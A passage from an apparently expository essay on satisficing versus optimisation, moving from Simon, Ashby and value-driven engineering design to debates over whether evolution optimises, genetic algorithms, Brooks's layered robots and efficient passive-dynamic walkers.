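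Then Hugo passes up a meal because he prefers white bread to rye. He starts to keep records, gives his favourite foods 10 or 15 points each, and ends up walking twenty or thirty miles a day while his scores go down. According to Simon's theory, repeated failure should lower a person's aspirations, but Hugo's fall for only a few days before rising again. The story illustrates the theory but isn't evidence for it, because Simon wrote it so that any meal would do. Hugo would be right to inspect the food if the rye bread were sometimes poisonous.

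### Ashby's homeostat and Walter's tortoises

Two researchers in England had already built machines that worked in a similar way. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist, used the term "essential variables" for the quantities an animal must keep within limits to stay alive, such as its temperature and blood sugar. His homeostat, completed in 1948, had four electrical units, each with a needle on top whose position affected the other three. Each unit also had a switch with 25 settings, which Ashby had filled with random values, and the setting determined how the unit reacted to the others.

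A relay moved a unit's switch to its next setting only when that unit's needle swung too far from the middle. If the needles still did not settle, the switch moved again. The four switches together had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, and the homeostat kept the first one it found that held the needles steady. When Ashby reversed a connection or tied two needles together, the homeostat searched until it found a combination that worked with the change.

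This is satisficing in hardware, with the limits on the needles as the aspiration level and no means of ranking one steady combination above another. But the machine rejects a setting only after a needle has gone out of bounds, which would be a poor way to tune a robot that works near people. Blind search also scales badly. If each unit has an even chance of settling on a given try, four units will settle together about once in 16 tries, but 40 units will do so only about once in a trillion. Ashby recognised this difficulty and argued that a large system can adapt only if its parts can settle separately.

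The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two wheeled robots, which he called tortoises, in Bristol in 1948 and 1949. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor and only two electronic valves in place of nerve cells. With a full battery, a tortoise wandered, approached moderate light and turned away from bright light. When the battery ran low, it stopped avoiding bright light and could follow a lamp into its hutch to recharge. Like the organism in the maze, it explored until its energy ran low and then went to replenish it.

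Miłkowski (2016) reports in *Models of Environment* that Simon acknowledged the similarity to Walter's robots in his 1956 paper. *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001* lists Ashby among the influences on Simon. Simon's organism has a simpler task than Ashby's homeostat, because it only has to find food and doesn't have to rearrange its own workings.

### Design as generating and testing

Simon applied the same ideas to engineers in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969. The third edition (Simon, 1996) has a chapter on the "science of design", which treats design as a search through possibilities that nobody has listed in advance. The designer generates a candidate, tests it against a set of requirements, and uses what went wrong to generate another.

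These cycles can be nested. Someone planning a road first picks a broad strip of country and estimates what a road through it would cost. The planner draws routes within the strip only if it looks promising, and surveys only the better routes in detail. The order of the work affects the result, and Simon saw this as one source of style. An architect who starts with the rooms and fits a façade around them will usually produce a different house from one who starts with the façade, though both houses may meet the client's brief.

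The University of Colorado's *Chapter 2*, a set of course notes on the book, describes the designer as choosing between the optimal decision for an imaginary simplified world and a decision that is good enough. Its examples include where to put warehouses and how a travelling salesman should order his visits. With 20 cities, the salesman has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips. A computer could eventually list them all, so they are "given" in an abstract sense, but the list would come too late to help him plan his trip.

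The travelling salesman problem is now a weak example. By 2006 mathematicians had found a tour of 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, without listing every possible tour. But they knew all the points and distances at the start. A designer often has to invent options, as the people who refused to choose among Simon's hot-dog stands did, and a faster algorithm for comparing options does not produce new ones.

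### Requirements and the people who meet them

An engineering specification turns the client's wishes into aspiration levels. The requirement "The robot shall stop within half a metre from a speed of one metre a second" sets a quantity, a level and a test condition. The robot either passes or fails, as in Simon's two-valued payoff, and a supplier whose robot passes every test has fulfilled the contract. American defence officials often set two levels for each important quantity, a "threshold" that the system must reach and an "objective" that they would like it to reach.

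As we would expect from Simon's theory, engineers adjust these levels when they ask a client for a waiver or renegotiate a range or a weight. This is safest when the contract states which levels are negotiable, because engineers who are running late start to see every number as negotiable.

Whether designers work this way is a question about behaviour, and Simon thought economists had neglected such questions. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he complained that most people who studied how decisions are made came from outside economics, and that leading economists, including Milton Friedman, had treated such work as outside their subject.

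Engineering researchers did take up the idea. Ullman, Dietterich and Stauffer (1988), in *A Model of the Mechanical Design Process Based on Empirical Data*, analysed sound and video recordings of five mechanical designers at work. The designers refined and patched an initial concept rather than comparing several complete designs. They considered alternatives only within short episodes of work on particular problems. Ball, Maskill and Ormerod (1998) reported the same preference for an early idea in *Satisficing in Engineering Design*.

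One drawback of stopping at the first acceptable idea is that it may be close to whatever the designer saw last. In *Design Fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith asked people to design, among other things, a cheap disposable coffee cup that would not spill. They told everyone to avoid straws and mouthpieces, but showed half of them an example that had both. Those who saw the example were more likely to include the forbidden features.

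These are small studies, mostly of short exercises, and a real aircraft involves many more people. They support Simon's description of designers fairly well. But they don't show that engineers should satisfice, and one school of engineers thinks the habit wastes a great deal of money.

### The case for maximising value

George Hazelrigg, who ran the engineering design programme at the US National Science Foundation, took the opposing view in *A Framework for Decision-Based Engineering Design* (1998). He argued that design is decision-making, and that decision theory already explains how to make decisions. The designer should predict each option's possible results and their probabilities, give each result a utility (a number that measures how much the decision-maker wants it), and choose the option with the highest expected utility. A company makes products to earn money, so the utility should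 depend on profit, which depends on price, cost and how many people will buy.

Hazelrigg objected to requirements because they remove options before anyone has worked out what each is worth. He also doubted that a firm could learn what its customers require just by asking them. Suppose three nurses rank the hospital's three robots. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority has no favourite. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining such rankings breaks at least one of a short list of reasonable conditions. Hazelrigg concluded that design methods built on "what the customer wants" can give incoherent results, and that a firm avoids the problem by maximising its own profit.

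Paul Collopy and Peter Hollingsworth applied similar reasoning to large aerospace projects in *Value-Driven Design* (2011). Project managers divide the requirements for a whole aircraft among the teams that make its parts, and this can hide worthwhile trades between teams. Suppose the hospital's robot may weigh at most 40 kilograms, and its manager allots 20 to the battery team and 20 to the frame team. The battery team meets its limit by using expensive cells, and one more kilogram would save it £900 a robot. The frame team could remove a kilogram beyond what its limit requires for £100 a robot. If the manager moved one kilogram of the allowance from the frame to the battery, the robot would weigh the same and cost £800 less. Neither team has any reason to propose this, since both already meet their limits.

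Value-driven design would replace both teams' weight limits with a price, say £400 per kilogram. The frame team would then remove a kilogram, because doing so costs only £100, and the battery team would add one, because doing so saves £900. The price comes from a model of the whole product's value. The teams also keep improving their parts beyond the point where a requirement would have let them stop.

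Long lists of requirements are also hard to meet in full. A project with 100 independent requirements and a 95 per cent chance of meeting each has a 0.6 per cent chance of meeting them all. Teams that are going to miss a requirement then spend heavily on small gains, while teams with room to spare do nothing.

The evidence for this approach is weaker than the argument for it. Collopy and Hollingsworth pointed to the long record of late and over-budget aerospace and defence projects, but optimistic bids and changes of mind in government also cause overruns. Other support comes from design studies. Castagne, Curran and Collopy (2009), for example, chose the dimensions of aircraft fuselage panels by their effect on profit rather than by weight or manufacturing cost alone. Such a study can show that designing to the usual targets produces a different panel. But a panel chosen to maximise profit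 in a model will always be the most profitable one in that model, and the comparison is valid only if the model is right about fuel prices and airline behaviour.

Public projects are harder to value because they make no profit. In the late 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked contractors to model the value of replacing one large satellite with a cluster of small ones. Each team had to build its own model of what the mission was worth. DARPA cancelled the programme in 2013 before launching anything, so nobody learned which model was right.

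### The satisficers' answer

Simon had given part of the reply in 1955, when he wrote that a chooser generally lacks the weights needed to combine different goals into a single score. Hazelrigg answers that a firm can weigh its goals in money. This is persuasive for a fuselage panel but less so for the hospital, where the managers cannot agree on the price of a near-miss.

Other critics questioned the use of Arrow's theorem. Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, argued that cost and weight are not voters. Arrow's conditions allow only rankings, whereas an engineer can say that a large saving in weight matters more than a small rise in cost. This removes one argument against combining several criteria, though the engineer must still choose how to combine them.

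Farrokh Mistree, a mechanical engineer, has worked since the 1980s on a method that starts from targets. In his "compromise decision support problem", the designer sets hard limits and a target for each goal, and a computer searches for the design with the smallest weighted total of shortfalls. Suppose the hospital's targets are 120 deliveries and 0.2 near-misses a day, and each shortfall is measured as a fraction of its target. Robot A falls short by 0.17 on deliveries and meets the near-miss target. Robot C falls short by 0.04 on deliveries and 0.15 on near-misses, a total of 0.19, and robot B falls short by 1.6 on near-misses. With equal weights, A is the best compromise. If deliveries count double, A's total rises to 0.33 and C's to 0.23, which makes C the best.

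This method uses weights again, and the computer is minimising something, so a strict reader of Simon might call it optimisation with targets. It is still related to satisficing, because a design scores no better for exceeding a target and Mistree's group does not treat the computer's answer as final. In papers from the 2020s, Lin Guo, Mistree and colleagues argue that engineering models are always incomplete and somewhat wrong, so the exact optimum of a model is often a bad choice for the real system. They vary the weights and limits and look for designs that stay good enough across the variations.

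In the workshop, for example, the best plan is to make 24 pumps and 24 fans, which uses every hour of machining and assembly, so one broken machine makes the plan impossible. Making 22 of each earns £1,232, about 8 per cent less, and leaves four hours of machining and six of assembly free. If the planner knows how often machines break, an optimiser can include breakdowns in the model, and the best plan will then have some slack too. But Guo and Mistree are mainly concerned with errors that nobody has quantified.

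Neither side has won. Hazelrigg argued his case again in *Toward a Theory of Systems Engineering* (2022), written with the mathematician Donald Saari, which starts from the single preference "I want the best system I can get." Most large engineering organisations, however, still write requirements. Konstantinos Katsikopoulos observed in *Coherence and Correspondence in Engineering Design* (2009) that Hazelrigg's side judges a method by whether it is logically consistent, while its opponents judge it by whether it leads to good products. An experiment could settle the second question, but it would require developing a product such as an airliner twice, which nobody is likely to fund.

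A customer can also use both methods in one contract. In December 1907 the US Army invited bids for a flying machine that could carry two people and stay up for an hour. It set a target speed of 40 miles an hour and said it would reject any machine slower than 36. It would deduct 10 per cent of the price for each mile an hour below the target and pay 10 per cent more for each one above, up to 44. The Wright brothers' aeroplane averaged about 42.5 miles an hour in its 1909 trial, and the Army paid them $30,000 instead of the basic $25,000. Speed was the only feature the officers had to price, and for everything else they asked only that the machine be good enough.

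## Does evolution optimise? The dispute in biology and computing, 1970s to 1990s

Engineers still cite living things as proof that optimisation produces good machines. They argue that natural selection favours the organisms that leave the most offspring, so over many generations it maximises fitness, which in biology means expected reproductive success. This process has produced eyes and wings that engineers struggle to copy, so an engineer who picks a measure and maximises it the same way should get good designs too. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, sums up what many people heard in the 1970s: "Let us apply its methods to engineering and we'll work wonders ourselves!"

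Ingo Rechenberg, a student in Berlin, had already used random variation and selection to reduce the drag on a plate in a wind tunnel in 1964. The plate was made of six flat strips joined by five hinges, each with 51 possible angles, which allowed about 345 million (51⁵) shapes. Starting from a zigzag, he changed the angles slightly at random, measured the drag, and kept the new shape only if the drag had fallen. Within a few hundred trials the plate was nearly flat, which is the shape with the least drag.

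Rechenberg's method worked because he never changed the measure or the set of possible shapes and always kept the better of two shapes. Nothing guarantees these conditions in a wild population. If one animal in a population of 1,000 has a new mutation that gives it 1 per cent more offspring on average, the mutation has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population, according to a formula that the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1962. Random events usually eliminate it while it is rare. If the advantage is 0.01 per cent, the chance is 0.06 per cent, barely above the 0.05 per cent for a mutation that makes no difference.

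### Jacob's tinkerer

In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the French biologist François Jacob doubted that evolution has an engineer's freedom. He wrote that an engineer works from a plan, with materials and tools made for the job, and that a good engineer comes close to the best that the technology of the time allows. He compared natural selection to a tinkerer who makes "some kind of workable object" out of string, wood and old cardboard.

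His example of the lung shows how this happens. Some freshwater fish lived in stagnant pools with too little oxygen, and began swallowing air and absorbing oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger wall absorbed more, so selection favoured fish with pouches in the oesophagus, which over time became lungs. Each step had to work better than the one before in the fish that had it, so evolution could never reach a better lung if the only route to it passed through fish that breathed worse.

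Jacob found the same thing in molecules. A useful new protein is very unlikely to arise from a random string of amino acids, but cells sometimes copy a gene by accident. One copy can keep its original function while the other accumulates mutations, some of which may give it a new one. He also compared the eyes of the octopus and of vertebrates, which work in almost the same way, except that the light-sensitive cells point towards the light in the octopus and away from it in vertebrates. The vertebrate arrangement puts nerve fibres in front of these cells and leaves a blind spot. That looks like a mistake, although Franze and colleagues reported in 2007 that some cells in the retina guide light through the layers in front, much as optical fibres do.

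Jacob compared the human brain to a jet engine on an old horse cart, but he relied on a theory of separate "emotional" and "rational" layers that most neuroscientists have since abandoned. His contrast between tinkerers and engineers also idealises engineers. The mechanical designers whom Ullman and colleagues recorded in the 1980s worked more like tinkerers, patching an early idea instead of working out the best one.

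Tinkering resembles satisficing in that anything that works well enough can survive. But Jacob's tinkerer keeps retouching the object for millions of years, while a satisficer would stop once it worked well enough. His argument is strongest against the idea that evolution finds the best of all possible designs. It leaves open whether selection finds the best design within reach of the starting point.

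### Maynard Smith's models

John Maynard Smith designed aircraft during the Second World War before he became a biologist. In *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978), he defended the use of optimisation to study evolution. A biologist who builds an optimality model has to make assumptions about what options the animal has, what selection is maximising, and how offspring inherit the trait. The next step is to work out the best option and compare it with what the animal does. Maynard Smith insisted that a failed prediction counts against those assumptions, and that the comparison does not test whether nature optimises in general.

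Geoffrey Parker's study of dung flies is a standard example. A male that mates for longer fertilises more of the female's eggs, but each extra minute adds less and takes time from searching for another female. Parker measured how the gain shrinks by mating females with both a normal male and one he had sterilised with radiation. He found that a male spends about 156 minutes finding a female and guarding her afterwards. The model based on these measurements predicted that matings should last about 41 minutes, and the observed average was about 36.

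We can see what this gap costs the fly from a simplified version of the model. Let the share of eggs fertilised after t minutes be 1 − e^(−t/16). The male's rate of success is then

(1 − e^(−t/16)) / (156 + t),

which is highest at about 41 minutes. At 36 minutes it is only half a per cent lower. Selection for the last few minutes is therefore weak, and small errors in the measurements could also account for the difference.

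The model needs a single measure to compare eggs gained now with time lost later. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, describe reproductive value as a common currency for comparing different actions. An animal that leaves its burrow to feed gains energy and risks death, and both affect how many offspring it can expect. A biologist can therefore measure, in principle, how much food makes up for a given danger. The hospital that was choosing a delivery robot had no such fact to guide it when it decided how much a near-miss should count. Even if evolution does maximise fitness, an engineer cannot infer from this what a machine should maximise.

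The assumption about heredity matters because the fittest type may not breed true. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects people against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. Suppose people with one copy have a fitness of 1, those with none 0.9 and those with two 0.2. The variant's frequency stops changing when it makes up one in nine copies of the gene. Only about 20 per cent of babies are then born with the best combination, because two parents with one copy each can have children with two copies, one or none. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, say modellers usually justify leaving such details out by expecting selection to overcome any genetic or developmental constraint on an important trait.

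### The spandrels of San Marco

Richard Lewontin, a geneticist at Harvard, objected that a trait can spread without making a species any better suited to its surroundings. His example, in *Adaptation* (1978), is an insect whose young compete for a limited supply of food. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs a female lays will spread quickly, because females with the mutation have more young than those without it. Once all the females have it, the food supports no more adults than before, but the young are more crowded, and the species may even be more likely to die out.

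Maynard Smith's own work on animal contests leads to a similar result. Suppose two animals meet over food worth 2 units, and an injured animal loses 4. "Doves" share the food, so each averages 1. A "hawk" takes all of it from a dove, but when two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning the food or being injured, so they average −1. A single hawk in a population of doves gets 2, so hawks multiply until they make up half the population, at which point both types average 0.5. Selection has favoured the more successful animal at every step, yet the average gain has halved. Maynard Smith called the end point an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can beat once most of the population follows it.

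*The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), by Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, is the best-known attack on optimisation in biology. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces left where a dome rests on arches. Any dome set on arches produces them, but mosaics fill those in St Mark's in Venice so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted triangles to decorate. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists make the same mistake when they break an organism into separate traits and invent a story about what each is for. They added that when a trait looks less than perfect, biologists call it a compromise between competing demands, and so treat even the imperfection as a product of adaptation.

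Gould and Lewontin listed other explanations for a trait. It can spread by chance, or it can come along with another trait that selection favours, as a spandrel comes with an arch. An animal's body plan and way of developing may also rule out most alternatives. Gould later said in *The Pattern of Life's History* that he had written nearly all of the paper. He did not doubt that selection happens, and said the paper's target was the idea that selection accounts for everything in the form of organisms.

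Parker and Maynard Smith replied in 1990 that optimality models improve our understanding of particular adaptations and do not set out to show that selection produces optimal solutions. The biologist proposes constraints, works out what would be best within them, and learns from any mismatch between that prediction and what the animals do. For example, Parker and Leigh Simmons later took account of male size in dung flies, because large males fertilise eggs faster and should stop mating sooner.

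This answers the charge that modellers assume perfection, but a modeller could still rescue any failed prediction by adding another constraint. In 1987 Pierce and Ollason published eight reasons why optimal foraging theory was "a complete waste of time", including that nobody could properly test it. The dung fly model is less open to this problem, because Parker measured the fertilisation curve and the search time separately from the mating lengths he wanted to predict. Orzack and Sober proposed a stricter test, in which a biologist builds a model that includes selection but no other evolutionary force, then checks whether it predicts the trait accurately. They defined adaptationism as the claim that such models would succeed for most traits, which biologists can only find out by testing many of them.

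### Are muscles optimal?

A similar dispute arose over how the brain controls the body. The wrist has more muscles than it needs, so many combinations of muscle effort produce the same push. Neuroscientists had borrowed the theory behind Kalman's regulator to predict which combination people use, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared efforts.

Suppose two equally good muscles must together supply a pull of 2 units. The total squared effort is lowest, at 2, when each supplies 1. If one muscle stops working, the optimal response is to switch it off and have the other supply 2, which raises the total squared effort to 4. A person who did more of the same would drive both muscles at 2, for a total of 8.

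De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012) tested this in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*. Volunteers moved a cursor to targets on a screen by pushing with a wrist that was held still. A computer calculated the force from electrical recordings of their wrist muscles, so the researchers could change the effect of each muscle without touching the wrist. When the researchers made one muscle useless in the simulation, the volunteers drove all their muscles harder, including the useless one. When the researchers made a muscle's output erratic, the volunteers kept using it. Damaging a real muscle through exercise did not change the pattern either. De Rugy and colleagues concluded that the brain recalls "good-enough" patterns rather than calculating the best one.

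The volunteers had only a short time to adjust. Their brains also received conflicting signals, because simulated paralysis leaves the feeling in the muscle unchanged. Berger and colleagues (2013) used similar "virtual surgeries" and found that people adapted much faster when they could recombine their usual groups of muscles than when they needed new groupings. This fits the idea of habit but also shows that habits can change.

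Selinger and colleagues (2015) got a result more favourable to optimisation. They fitted walkers with leg braces that made their normal step rate take more energy than a faster or slower one. Within minutes the walkers moved to the new rate that took the least energy, even though this saved less than 5 per cent of their energy. In a follow-up in 2019, however, many walkers kept to their old rate until the experimenters led them to try one that took less energy. People seem to improve on a habit once they have felt something better, rather than work out the best movement in advance. None of these experiments tests whether evolution optimises, because selection could well have favoured a brain that relies on good habits.

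### The genetic algorithm

While biologists argued about whether evolution optimises, computer scientists were writing programs that imitated it. John Holland of the University of Michigan set out the theory of the genetic algorithm in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975). In *Genetic Algorithms Are NOT Function Optimizers*, De Jong explains the method with the deliberately easy problem of finding the number between 0 and 4 that has the largest square.

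The program writes each number as a string of 14 binary digits, where fourteen 0s stand for 0 and fourteen 1s for 4. It then repeats a short cycle.

1. Start with a population of random strings.
2. Calculate each string's fitness, which here is the square of its number.
3. Pick parents at random, giving each string a chance in proportion to its fitness.
4. Make new strings by swapping parts of two parents (crossover) and occasionally flipping a digit (mutation).
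5. Replace the old population with the new one and go back to step 2.

Two strings from De Jong's first generation show how crossover can help. The string 01111100010011 stands for 1.94 and has a fitness of 3.8. The string 11001010100000 stands for 3.16 and has a fitness of 10.0, so it is more than two and a half times as likely to become a parent. If the program cuts both strings after the second digit and swaps the tails, one child is 11111100010011, which stands for 3.94 and has a fitness of 15.5, close to the maximum of 16. The other child has a fitness of only 1.4 and will probably leave no descendants.

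In De Jong's run, nearly every string began with 1 after a few generations, and with 11 soon afterwards. But the population never settled on the perfect string, fourteen 1s. That string is among the 26 he prints for generation 200, but it has gone by generation 500, when the best string scores 15.99.

The perfect string tends to disappear because it leaves, on average, fewer than one exact copy of itself per generation. Its fitness is 16 and the average by then is about 15.9, so it can expect about 1.005 offspring. If each digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping, a child escapes mutation 87 per cent of the time, which lowers the expected number of exact copies to about 0.87. Crossover reduces the number further.

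De Jong, a former student of Holland's, argued in 1992 that people who called the genetic algorithm a poor optimiser misunderstood its purpose. Holland wanted robust systems that adapt when information is noisy and conditions change. In Holland's analysis, the algorithm has much the same task as an agent in a multi-armed bandit problem, which is to win as much as possible in total over a limited number of trials. De Jong thought this was the best description available, whether or not real programs live up to the theory. So he did not deny that the algorithm optimises something. It pursues a high total over the whole run, while an engineer usually wants the single best design at the end.

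These aims conflict near the top of the scale. If scores run from 0 to 100, most strings in the population soon score between 99 and 100. A string that scores 100 is then only 0.012 per cent more likely to become a parent than one that scores 99.988. That difference hardly matters to anyone who wants a high total. De Jong said the algorithm lacked a "killer instinct".

### How engineers made it optimise

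Engineers changed the algorithm to suit their own aim. The simplest change was to keep a record of the best string found so far, outside the population, so that they still had it when its descendants died out.

They also rescaled the scores. If the worst string in the population scores 99.98, subtracting 99.98 from every score turns 99.988 and 100 into 0.008 and 0.020, which makes the better string two and a half times as likely to be a parent. Another method selects by rank alone, so the best string has the same advantage over the worst however close their scores are. This slows early progress but strengthens selection late in the search. Many engineers also adopted "elitism", always copying the best string into the next generation, much as Rechenberg had kept his best plate.

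De Jong warned that each change has drawbacks. Elitism can trap the search on a low peak when the landscape has several. Engineers had no theory to help them choose a scaling or ranking rule. Once they had altered the algorithm, Holland's mathematical results no longer necessarily applied.

The choice of code could also make the search fail. In ordinary binary, 63 is 0111111 and 64 is 1000000, so the two neighbouring numbers differ in all seven digits. A population that has settled on 64 would need seven simultaneous mutations to reach 63. Engineers can use a code in which neighbours always differ by one digit, but De Jong noted that without knowing the problem, one can always pick a bad representation. In 1997 Wolpert and Macready proved the related "no free lunch" theorem, that no search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible objectives. Evolution's methods may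 therefore not suit an engineer's problem, even though they succeed in nature.

Toffoli thought the larger obstacle was writing the fitness function. Suppose an engineer wants to evolve a camera. If only a working camera scores, every early attempt gets zero and selection cannot favour one over another. The engineer could reward a lens, then a light-tight box, then a shutter, but someone who can list those steps in the right order already knows most of what it takes to design a camera. Cheetahs evolved without this difficulty because their ancestors did not have to become fast. They might equally have survived through stealth, and we call the cheetah a design for speed only because we know the outcome.

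Toffoli added that much of evolution's progress comes from a changing standard of success. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light and leaves more seedlings, so the wood becomes taller and the next tree has to be taller still. An engineering contract, by contrast, fixes the target. He concluded that genetic algorithms were excellent for open-ended exploration but no better than rival methods for designing to a specification, and that their role in engineering by 2000 was modest. De Jong was more positive about the modified versions, which he said had already proved useful on many difficult problems. He also suggested that engineers could often use the algorithm to find good answers quickly instead of seeking the best one. Researchers evolving robot controllers at the University of Sussex in the 1990s likewise treated artificial evolution as adaptation more than optimisation.

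### Where biologists stand now

The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen has made the most sustained mathematical case that selection does optimise. Grafen blames the long disagreement on different ideas of what "fitness optimisation" means, and argues that, with precise definitions, selection leads towards it in a very strong sense. Roughly, his results link the statement that every organism is doing the best it can with the options it has to the statement that selection has nothing left to change.

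Metz (2008) shows that a much stricter condition applies to a simpler claim, often assumed by biologists, that selection maximises r, the rate at which a type multiplies. The claim is true only if changes in the environment, including those the organisms themselves cause, never alter the ranking of types by r. Hawks and doves break this condition because each type does better when surrounded by the other. Toffoli's trees also break it, since the best height depends on the neighbours. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), argues that Grafen's results do not establish a general principle of maximisation either. He advises biologists to look for principles that hold under stated conditions, then to check that a given trait evolved under those conditions.

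The notes to a textbook chapter, *ch20 Notes*, similarly state in one heading that much of evolution "Can Be Understood as Optimization" and in another that constraints on what is possible define the optimum. As evidence, the notes cite an experiment by Ibarra and colleagues (2002) on the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The researchers used a model of the cell's chemistry to calculate the fastest growth it could achieve on glycerol, an unfamiliar food. The bacteria grew more slowly at first, but after 40 days, or about 700 generations, they had evolved to grow at the predicted rate.

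The laboratory had fixed the food and selected only for fast growth, so this is probably as close to Rechenberg's wind tunnel as living things will get. But evolution does not always reach a visible optimum, even in a constant environment. Richard Lenski's group has kept twelve populations of the same species in unchanging conditions since 1988. When Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski analysed 50,000 generations of them in 2013, the bacteria were still getting fitter, and the curve that best fitted the data had no upper limit.

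## Robots and planners built to be good enough, from the 1980s

Roboticists had practical reasons to doubt optimisation. In the early 1980s a mobile robot usually built a model of the room from its sensor readings, used the model to plan its actions and then carried out the plan. Planning was slow, and the room could change before the robot moved. Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that when a robot took a wrong turn, researchers often had to chase it to press its emergency stop button.

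### Brooks's layers

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, divided the problem of controlling a robot into eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders, at level 2 it explores, and at level 3 it builds maps and plans routes. Level 7 includes reasoning about how other objects behave. The engineer builds a complete controller for level 0, debugs it, and never alters it again. The engineer then adds each later level as a new layer on top of a robot that already works.

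Brooks's robot had a ring of 12 sonar sensors. Its lowest layer treated every nearby object as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that fell with the square of the distance, and added up the pushes. If the total was large enough, the robot moved in the direction of the combined push. A separate module stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. The next layer picked a new heading every ten seconds or so, adjusted it to avoid obstacles, and sent the result over a wire to replace the lowest layer's command. Brooks called this suppression. If the upper layer failed to produce a command in time, the lower layer's command got through, and the robot still avoided obstacles.

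Brooks's robot has no part that scores the consequences of each action for all its goals, which it would need to maximise a single objective. Its modules share no memory and exchange only short messages, some of which get lost. Each module does one small job, often with a threshold, such as ignoring any movement that would take less than a second. The designer sets the priorities between goals in advance, through the wiring. Brooks cited Herbert Simon for one of his starting assumptions, that complex behaviour may reflect a complex environment more than a complex controller.

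The robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, although Brooks admitted that the people in its way had been careful to move slowly. With only the lowest level running, two people could herd it through doorways. Sometimes a sonar error made the robot choose a destination behind a wall. It then stopped where the pull of the destination and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out, until another module detected that it was idle and searched for a new destination. Brooks had finished only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

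Gat, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports that robots of this kind were soon speeding around while conventional ones were still planning. The most ambitious was Herbert, which searched offices for empty drink cans. It was very unreliable, and Gat found no record that it had ever completed the whole task without a mistake. Upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could force engineers to redesign everything above it. The lack of memory also caused problems. When a sonar pulse bounces off a smooth wall at an angle and doesn't return, a robot that reacts only to its current readings behaves as if the wall had vanished.

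By the early 1990s at least three groups had put a planner back into their robots. In their designs, fast control loops keep the robot moving safely, a slow planner looks ahead, and a layer between them decides which loop to run. Since nobody can build control loops that never fail, Gat recommended that the loops be able to detect their own failures, so that a layer above can try something else.

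Simpler jobs suited the original approach better. In 2002 iRobot, which Brooks had co-founded, released the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Early models had no map and cleaned a room by spiralling, following walls and changing direction after each bump. They covered some patches many times but usually got the room clean enough.

### Cheap design and walking machines

Rolf Pfeifer of the University of Zurich made reliance on the surroundings a design principle. In *Understanding Intelligence* (1999), he and Christian Scheier called it "cheap design", the principle that a robot needs less machinery and computation if its builders exploit the physics of its body and surroundings.

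One of Pfeifer's favourite examples came from Maris and te Boekhorst (1996), who put small robots in an arena scattered with blocks. Each robot had a sensor on either side of its front and turned away from whatever it detected. Neither sensor could detect a block directly ahead, so the robot pushed it along. When a second block came into range at one side, the robot turned away and left the first block beside the second. The robots gradually gathered the blocks into heaps, although nothing in their program measured tidiness or represented a heap.

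A walking machine can rely even more on its body. Since the nineteenth century, toymakers have sold figures that waddle down a slope with no motor. In the late 1980s the aeronautical engineer Tad McGeer studied such walkers, hoping that engineers could perfect an unpowered machine and then add a small motor, as the Wright brothers had done with gliders. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) presented three robots built this way, at Cornell, Delft and MIT, which walked on level ground.

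Engineers compare walkers by dividing the energy each one uses by the product of its weight and the distance it travels. The figures below come from *Supporting Online Material for Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (2005) and an earlier draft by the same team, *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (2004). The second column counts only the mechanical work of the motors or muscles.

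| Walker | Total energy cost | Mechanical work cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Person | About 0.2 | About 0.05 |
| Honda's Asimo | 3.2 | About 1.6 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |

Asimo, the best-known humanoid of the time, used 16 times as much energy for its weight as the Cornell robot to travel the same distance. The Delft robot wasted most of its energy reducing the pressure of its gas supply. The MIT robot was even less efficient because it was light and slow but carried a powerful computer. Its energy use, divided by its weight and the distance it travelled, was 10.5.

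According to the draft, Honda's engineers designed Asimo's control for stability and smooth motion, and Asimo could climb stairs, turn and avoid obstacles. The comparison therefore does not show that they optimised badly. The Cornell robot could only walk forwards. Even when well tuned, it set off successfully in about 30 per cent of attempts, and on average one part broke per day of testing. Its builders aimed for low energy use, but they gave up a possible fourfold saving to keep the control simple, and they estimated that the robot's mechanical work could still fall by a factor of ten. Although far from the optimum, it easily beat Asimo on energy use, which Asimo's designers had not put first. It did so largely because its body lets the legs swing by themselves, an advantage that Honda's engineers could not have gained by optimising the movements of Asimo's motor-driven joints.

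Simple mechanical design can also make optimisation easier. The MIT robot learned to walk on the flat by trial and error, adjusting its ankles to minimise a measure of how far each step departed from a steady gait. It learned within about 20 minutes, because its body could already walk downhill with its ankles locked. The resulting controller was more stable than any the team could design by hand.

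Cornell's next walker, Ranger, covered 65 kilometres on one battery charge in 2011, using 0.28 joules per newton of its weight for each metre walked. Its engineers had adjusted its basic gait by intuition, and that gait was good enough to set a record. Bhounsule and colleagues (2014) reported that a gait computed to minimise energy later cut energy use by about a third, to 0.19, in shorter trials.

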